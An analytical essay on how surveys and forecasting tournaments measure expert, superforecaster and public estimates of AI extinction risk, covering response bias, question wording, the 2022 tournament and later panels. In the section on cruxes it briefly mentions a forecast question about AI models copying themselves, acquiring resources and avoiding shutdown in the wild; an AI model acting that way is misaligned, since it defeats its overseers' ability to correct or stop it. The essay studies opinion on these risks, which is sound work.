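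The best test of whether fear of AI drew people to the survey used a question about how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said the topic was a particular interest. Those who had thought about it little or very little are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear, and their median risk estimate was still 5%.

We don't know what the people who didn't respond think, but we can work out how strong the bias would have to be to matter. Suppose that, in 2024, researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. They would then make up about 34% of the whole field instead of 51%, and the true median would be the answer at about the 37th percentile of responses, which is between 1% and 10%. For the true median to be below 1%, people who answered 1% or more would have to be over three times as likely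 to respond as the rest. That would be surprising, because the invitation didn't mention risk. Response bias could plausibly account for the rise in the median from 5% to 10%, but the field as a whole is probably still worried.

The test that best answers the charge of selection bias also weakens the case for listening to the respondents. If people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, then much of the 5% was a first guess by people who know a lot about machine learning but not much about how it might end the world. AI Impacts largely accepts this, and describes the figures as rough estimates that are mainly useful for showing that some people in the field are worried.

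People who work on the dangers of AI full-time give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit and agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. They have thought about the question far more than the average conference author, but they also chose their careers because they thought the danger was serious.

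Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this one.

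Field's result may mean that people become worried once they understand the arguments, or that worried people read the arguments while people who think the subject is silly never learn its vocabulary. The second pattern could appear even if the arguments were wrong, just as people who dismiss astrology may be the least familiar with its technical terms. A survey taken once can't separate these explanations. The other evidence for a link between knowledge and concern is weak, too. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought little about the subject didn't give a lower median, and Kestin and Soares found much the same in their Harvard audience.

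The AI Impacts survey also probably underrepresents people who build the most advanced systems, as the survey team acknowledges. It draws its list from conferences where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have been publishing less. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Staff at these companies see new systems months before anyone else, which might make them more or less worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the separate possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such people might expect both larger benefits and larger dangers.

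People who build AI may not say what they think. An employee who says publicly that her company's product could kill everyone risks her job and invites regulation. But the same claim makes the product sound powerful, which can help the company attract investors, and TVW reports the sceptics' argument that talk of doom could lead to rules that favour tech giants over smaller competitors. Safety researchers also have an interest in the danger being real, because otherwise they have wasted their careers. These motives must affect what people say in public, but they should matter less in a survey that doesn't attach names to answers. The one relevant check is reassuring, because the 2023 median was at least 5% both among respondents in industry and among those in universities.

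Respondents to newer surveys have seen the events of 2026, but these surveys are small. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers in the first nine days of October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. This looks like the same mixture of optimism and fear that AI Impacts found, though a survey of 103 people could easily miss a shift of several points.

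The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, all came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Others considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. A questionnaire that requires a percentage doesn't record this last view, because people who hold it either skip the question or write down a number they don't believe, and hardly anybody skipped the question in the AI Impacts survey.

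### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, some researchers missing from the surveys stated their views publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

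*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as describing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

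Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Hubinger's covers ten years. Irving gave no time limit. Williams's covers three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so he could consistently think the actual risk is much lower than 70% if he expected governments to step in. Even careful readers mix up such statements. According to the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article, safety researchers at Anthropic estimate a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". That combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, which is about six years earlier than the end of Hubinger's ten-year period.

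A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many people these speakers represent. A survey starts with a list of people and counts how many hold each view. Here the people with the most alarming views came forward, while colleagues who put the risk at 0.1% had no reason to resign or post about it. Strong fears were also not new among researchers. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, about 390 of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question (26%) put the risk at 25% or more. Roughly as many said 1% or less, so a newspaper could have filled a page in December 2024 with either frightening or reassuring estimates.

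The people who came forward also know each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the AI safety community "a small world" and mentions that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR, another prominent voice in the debate. People who read the same essays and talk regularly tend to reach similar conclusions, right or wrong. Five of them saying 10% is therefore much weaker evidence than five strangers saying it. Some prominent researchers outside that circle disagree with it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read, according to TVW.

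The September statements are better treated as testimony. Insiders have seen systems and internal results that the December 2024 respondents hadn't, and if those results are alarming, one well-placed insider could matter more than a thousand conference authors. But testimony is most useful when other people can check it, and so far they mostly can't. In November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, after four METR staff had spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary.

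## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Changing a question's wording can move AI researchers' forecasts by more than half a century. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports both dates and adds that the people who ran the survey are unsure why they are so far apart.

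Most people who read about these surveys probably see only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 round in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found evidence that the press and other commentators had reported that date far more widely than the date for occupations.

### Every task and every occupation

The first milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the second is full automation of labour (FAOL). Both definitions set the same standard and include instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

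A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better than humans could also do the surgeon's job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. The forecasts have put it much later in every round:

| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
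| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts asks different people each question, so the gap doesn't mean that any researcher gave contradictory answers. But it chooses who gets which question at random, so the two groups should have similar views, and most of the gap must come from the questions.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ, but they offer some possible reasons. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last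 to be automated.

The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap. The 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2047, while Adamczewski calculates that the forecast for FAOL reached only 20% in 2051. For the assumption alone to produce that difference, researchers would have to see about a 60% chance of a disaster that stops automation before the middle of the century (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), and hardly anyone thinks the chance is that high.

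The warm-up questions seem a better explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the job that will be hardest to automate has a difficult case in mind when the next question arrives, whereas "every task" is abstract and easy to accept without much thought. This is a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by dropping the warm-up for some respondents.

Some respondents may have misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, says full automation of labor (FAOL) "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's definition rules out that requirement. A researcher hurrying through the questionnaire could make the same mistake.

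Another part of the 2023 survey gives some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the survey's 24-year estimate for HLMI than to its 93-year estimate for FAOL. However, matching humans in one area is much easier than beating them at everything, so it ought to come sooner.

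### "By what year?" and "how likely?"

AI Impacts asks each of its timing questions in two formats. In the fixed-probability format, respondents give the number of years until an event becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-year format, they give the probability that it happens within 10 years, 20 years and a longer period. Each respondent sees only one format throughout the survey.

People with settled beliefs would give equivalent answers in either format. Someone who thinks HLMI is 50% likely by 2043 can say so by writing "2043" next to 50% or "50%" next to 2043. Adamczewski lists the raw median answers from 2023, and they are not equivalent:

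| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked for dates (the fixed-probability format) thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely after 20 years. Those asked for probabilities (the fixed-year format) put it at only 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probability format and 34 in the fixed-year format. The fixed-year format also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

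Wording has a large effect on forecasts for ordinary jobs too. In the fixed-year format, the median researcher gave machines a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probability format, only about 15% of researchers said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or later.

One possible reason is that in the fixed-probability format, respondents must say how many years it will take for the event to become 90% likely. Someone who doubts it ever will has to write down an enormous number. In the fixed-year format, the same person can write 0%, as at least half of respondents did when asked about FAOL within ten years. Neither format has a track record for events like these, so it would be hard to justify using only one.

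Grace and colleagues combine the answers from both question formats. They fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three answers to estimate that person's probability for every year. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. This method turns the forecasts of 17 years in one format and 34 in the other into a single forecast of 24 years, or 2047.

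The curves don't always fit, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters and each person gave three answers. One respondent said an event was 90% likely within 150 years, and the probability from the fitted curve was 99.98%. But Adamczewski tried more flexible curves and found they made little difference to the combined forecast.

Averaging probabilities matters more. (Averaging the dates wouldn't work, because a few respondents wrote such large numbers that the mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.) Suppose half of a group is certain that machines will be able to do every job by 2100 and the other half is certain that they won't. The average probability is 50%, although nobody in the group thinks the chance is 50%. The 2023 answers about FAOL were somewhat similar. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 included one large cluster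 near zero and another near 100%. The date of 2116 is roughly when the average of these divided answers reaches 50%, so it is a poor guide to what a typical researcher expects. Opinion on HLMI was less polarised.

Adamczewski suggests combining the task and occupation questions, taking the median probability for each year, and reporting a range. This gives a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He has only moderate confidence in combining the questions and very little in preferring the median to the mean. I would not put much weight on the combined 50% date, 2073, because it is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right. His measure of disagreement is useful, though. A quarter of researchers gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

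### Four ways to ask about extinction

Small changes in wording affect answers about extinction much less. In 2023, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What respondents estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
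|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 5% | 38% |

The second version has a higher median than the first, but it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Naming a cause may raise estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine. The gap between 47% and 51% could be chance, but the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, so the effect is probably real. It is small even though the median doubles, because a few more people choosing 10% can move the median from 5% to 10%.

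The mean answers differ more, at 16.2% for the first version and 9% for an extremely bad outcome. If anything, the second figure should have been higher, since respondents to that question were told to assume that HLMI would exist. But they also had to split their probability between that outcome and four others, which seems to have kept some people from giving very high answers.

AI Impacts argues that its finding of a median of at least 5% is robust because it holds across all four questions. That is fair for changes in wording, but all four questions asked for a percentage, so they can't show whether researchers would give similar answers in a different format.

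### Main worries and probabilities

A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

The same people could produce both results. A researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of one day causing extinction or disempowerment, and be sure that it is already spreading false information. She could then write "10%" in the AI Impacts survey and name false information as her main concern in the London survey. Even if every researcher put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10%, only 3% might name it as their main concern.

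The London result counts against the idea that extinction dominates researchers' worries, but it shows almost nothing about how likely they think extinction is. It also may not represent the field very well. AI Impacts points out that the London team wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, so it is not a neutral judge, though its own response rate was much higher.

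Agree-or-disagree questions produce different figures again. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, of whom 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" is as vague as "somewhat likely", so a researcher who put the chance at 5% could have answered either way.

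The severity of the outcome in the question can matter too. Grace and colleagues compare several 2023 results about jobs:

- 75% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs.
- 68% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll were concerned about mass unemployment.
- 50% of Americans in a YouGov poll were concerned about AI replacing jobs.
- 47% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless.

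Grace and colleagues suggest that fewer people worry about the more extreme scenarios. This fits the first and last results but not the middle two, where more people were concerned about mass unemployment than about AI replacing jobs, even though mass unemployment sounds worse. The samples and answer options also differed, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

### Percentages and odds

Percentages work badly for very small probabilities. Most people answer in whole numbers, and many stick to 1%, 5% and 10%. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million but answers in whole numbers has to choose between 0%, which suggests the event is impossible, and 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

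This kind of rounding can't explain the researchers' headline figures. AI Impacts argues that someone with a tiny probability in mind would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the many answers above 10% can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny probability. In 2024, about a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less. If they all meant zero, the mean of 18.3% would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the median would not change. But rounding does make it hard to tell how many researchers consider the risk negligible, because an answer of 1% could mean one in a hundred or practically nothing.

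The Forecasting Research Institute found a more serious problem when it asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in different ways. It showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the answers to the different versions differed by a factor of nearly one million. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million, far below the chance of being killed by lightning.

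The lower answers aren't obviously better. The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered. The examples may have helped people understand how small a probability can be. They may also have pulled the answers down, since someone who has just read about lightning deaths will have odds of one in hundreds of thousands in mind. Examples of common misfortunes might have had the opposite effect.

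The superforecasters, who have more practice at using small probabilities, gave an answer of 0.4%, or one in 250, which is about 80,000 times higher than one in 20 million. AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that has found such a large effect. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents might show a similar effect, though they expect the respondents' quantitative training to reduce it.

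The experiment is a good reason not to take any single number from the general public literally. If a change in format can move people's answers from a few per cent to one in many millions, they probably had no definite probability in mind before they were asked. The US public's median of 15% shows that many people consider extinction from AI a real possibility, but it is weak evidence that they would bet at those odds or give the same answer to a differently worded question.

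### A prediction about a future vote

Even a well-worded question can mislead if the people reporting the results describe it wrongly, as happened with the first report from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey. The institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

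LEAP plans to ask its panel in December 2030 whether the world most closely resembles the slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each one. Their average answer of 23% for "rapid" was the share of the panel they expected to choose it, not the probability they gave to that scenario.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability, as three imaginary experts can show:

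- Anna is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to disagree and choose "rapid". She sees almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it.
- Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. On average he expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid".
- Carla thinks there is a 46% chance that half the panel will choose "rapid", and a 54% chance that nobody will. Her average is also 23%.

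Anna, Ben and Carla would all answer 23%, although the chance that at least half the panel chooses "rapid" is close to zero for Anna, 23% for Ben and 46% for Carla. An expert who answers 23% could therefore resemble any of them.

The original report also left out the words "most closely". If AI wrote the novels and transformed research by 2030 but cured no cancers, panellists might still choose "rapid" as the nearest of the three descriptions. The chance that "rapid" is the best match could therefore be much higher than the chance that everything in the scenario happens.

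The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the problems. According to the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute had a sensible reason for asking the question this way, since no official statistic will record whether progress was "rapid", and a vote gives it a result to score forecasts against. But the corrected figure is a forecast of other people's opinions, and it can't be converted back into the probability in the original report.

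### A checklist for reading a survey figure

- Read the exact question. It may cover more outcomes than the headline does, or ask what machines could do when the headline is about what employers will do.
- Look for a deadline and any assumptions, such as continued scientific progress or no new regulation.
- Check the answer format. Dates, percentages, odds and open questions can produce very different results from similar people.
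- See whether the survey asked the question in another way. If it did, compare the results before quoting either of them.
- Find out what the number counts. "Half of researchers gave at least 10%" is a share of people, and "a 10% chance" is a probability.
- Look for the range of answers as well as the median or mean, especially if opinion might be split into two camps.
- Treat very small percentages from the public as rough, and don't read much into the difference between 1% and 0.1%.
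- Make sure that respondents were forecasting the event itself, and not how other people would later describe it.

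## Where do experts, trained forecasters and the public disagree about catastrophe?

AI experts put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this century about six times as high as superforecasters do. These estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Both groups answered the same questions in the same format, so wording can't explain the gap. According to Astral Codex Ten, the hope was that the two groups would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and agree on good estimates, but they were still far apart after months of argument.

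### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. But her table lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions, so she has probably swapped the two numbers. Only about 30 of the experts answered as specialists in AI. Others had backgrounds in fields such as synthetic biology or studied existential risk in general.

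Participants made individual forecasts and refined them in teams over four stages, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good written reasons.

In 2022, the institute could not reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100, so for questions about the years after 2030 it used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were, the higher they scored. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues for this method but acknowledges that the gains in knowledge might extend only one to five years ahead.

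Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone predicts other participants' forecasts. A forecaster who puts extinction at 20% and correctly guesses that the experts' median will be 3% scores well whether or not her own 20% is reasonable. People who scored well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, put it at 0.24%. That would be a reason to trust the lower forecasts if people with good reciprocal scores also made more accurate long-range forecasts, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters outscored experts mainly by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

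The table shows each group's median forecast. "Global catastrophe" has its usual definition, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Global catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
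| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing each group's extinction forecast for 2100 by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe, if one happened, was to kill almost everyone: about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. So the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and not much about whether the rest would then survive.

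They also disagreed about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was then little more than twice the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Much of the apparent confidence that AI is safe may therefore be doubt that it will become dangerous before 2100.

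Some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. The median expert gave extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The organisers' post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but this compares differences in percentage points. One reader of the post noted that nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The specialists' estimate is 7.4 times the superforecasters', close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI.

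Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. But when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued in comment threads with large teams of mostly anonymous people. One remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten what he'd written.

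### A longer argument between fewer people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people and better conditions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

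Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which people live comfortably but AI is permanently in charge would not count, though it would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey.

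The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. The project started just after GPT-4 came out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

Despite these different estimates, the two groups gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

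The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median rose to 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group. The ratio between the two medians fell, but the difference in percentage points grew.

The groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. This similarity deserves limited weight, because the question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, and nobody has a track record at forecasting a thousand years ahead. Still, the 30% forecast shows that the sceptics weren't dismissing the danger. If it were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100.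 The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at only 0.12%, so they must have expected most of the danger to come later or to take one of the milder forms.

### What would change their minds by 2030

Because they disagreed about the more distant future, the participants could not simply wait for the evidence. They looked instead for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas. The institute also considered suggestions from a separate project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which included interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

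A good crux needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect. To show how informative the best questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25%. She thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Her current estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

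0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So sceptics could not expect any question resolving by 2030 to move them far towards the concerned group.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down when operating in the wild. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If a group did find this, the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk would rise tenfold, to 1%. On average, though, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.48, about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues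 didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, and those could have a larger combined effect.

The sceptics and the concerned group would each learn most from whether people on their own side changed their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the XPT's superforecasters would raise their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.10%. Tribal loyalty could explain this pattern, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect their peers to change their minds only for good reasons.

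The median participant in either group would not change their estimate of existential risk in response to some widely discussed developments, such as US economic growth averaging 4% a year, the government requiring tests before AI systems are released, or AI becoming a partisan issue. The two groups could therefore see AI transform the economy and still disagree about extinction.

Conditional forecasts like these can change a lot from one exercise to another. The institute asked twice about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills people in two separate events of increasing size. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%, but in a slower exercise it was 17%, lower than the group's median if it didn't happen. Both answers are defensible, because the deaths would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten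 governments into controlling it.

### Explanations for the gap

In the 2023 project, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work, read recommended essays on AI risk and mostly summarised the concerned group's arguments in terms its members would recognise. Their median forecast moved by only 0.02 points. This counts against a natural explanation for the failure to agree in 2022, that superforecasters hadn't heard the arguments properly.

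A better explanation is that the groups start from different assumptions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes extinction within decades unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives.

These starting points lead the two groups to place the burden of proof differently. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. If there are five such steps, each with a 25% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of these, each with a 95% chance, the risk that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These invented figures come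 close to the two groups' opening medians, though no single step in either chain looks extreme. The arithmetic doesn't show which chain is more realistic or how many steps it should have.

Readers who commented on the institute's summary disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. One argued that people worried about AI need long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them. He thought the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against the case for high risk.

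That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it relies heavily on the superforecasters' records. They earned those records mostly on short-run questions, where predicting little change is usually right, so the records can't show how well they would recognise a real break with the past. The results since 2022 don't favour either side, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

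The choice of participants must also explain some of the gap. The institute picked the 22 people in the second project because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is not an estimate of how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. The XPT's experts were not a random sample either. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. About 42% of experts had been to one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters), which could have changed the mix of views among those who stayed.

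Selection can also make superforecasters look less worried than other good forecasters. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 with 1.9% on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The Metaculus figure is between the superforecasters' median and the experts', so forecasting regularly doesn't by itself lead people to very low estimates.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that when there is no prospect of feedback, people may look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how much risk other participants would see. The overestimate is the stronger evidence, because we would expect it of people who mostly talk to those who agree with them. The difference between long-range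 and short-range forecasts fits honest disagreement just as well, since someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable should give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100.

### A larger panel, with the public included

The XPT's figures come from about 30 AI experts who took part four years ago. The institute's current panel, LEAP, is larger and broader. It launched with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its surveys as monthly.

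LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. Most of the public participants were active in earlier studies, so they may be more interested in forecasting than most Americans, even though the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Participants also explain their answers in writing, and the institute plans to score the forecasts as questions resolve.

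The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks and included the forecasts mentioned earlier for a major harm event by 2050. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic (70%), followed by experts (62%) and the public (35%).

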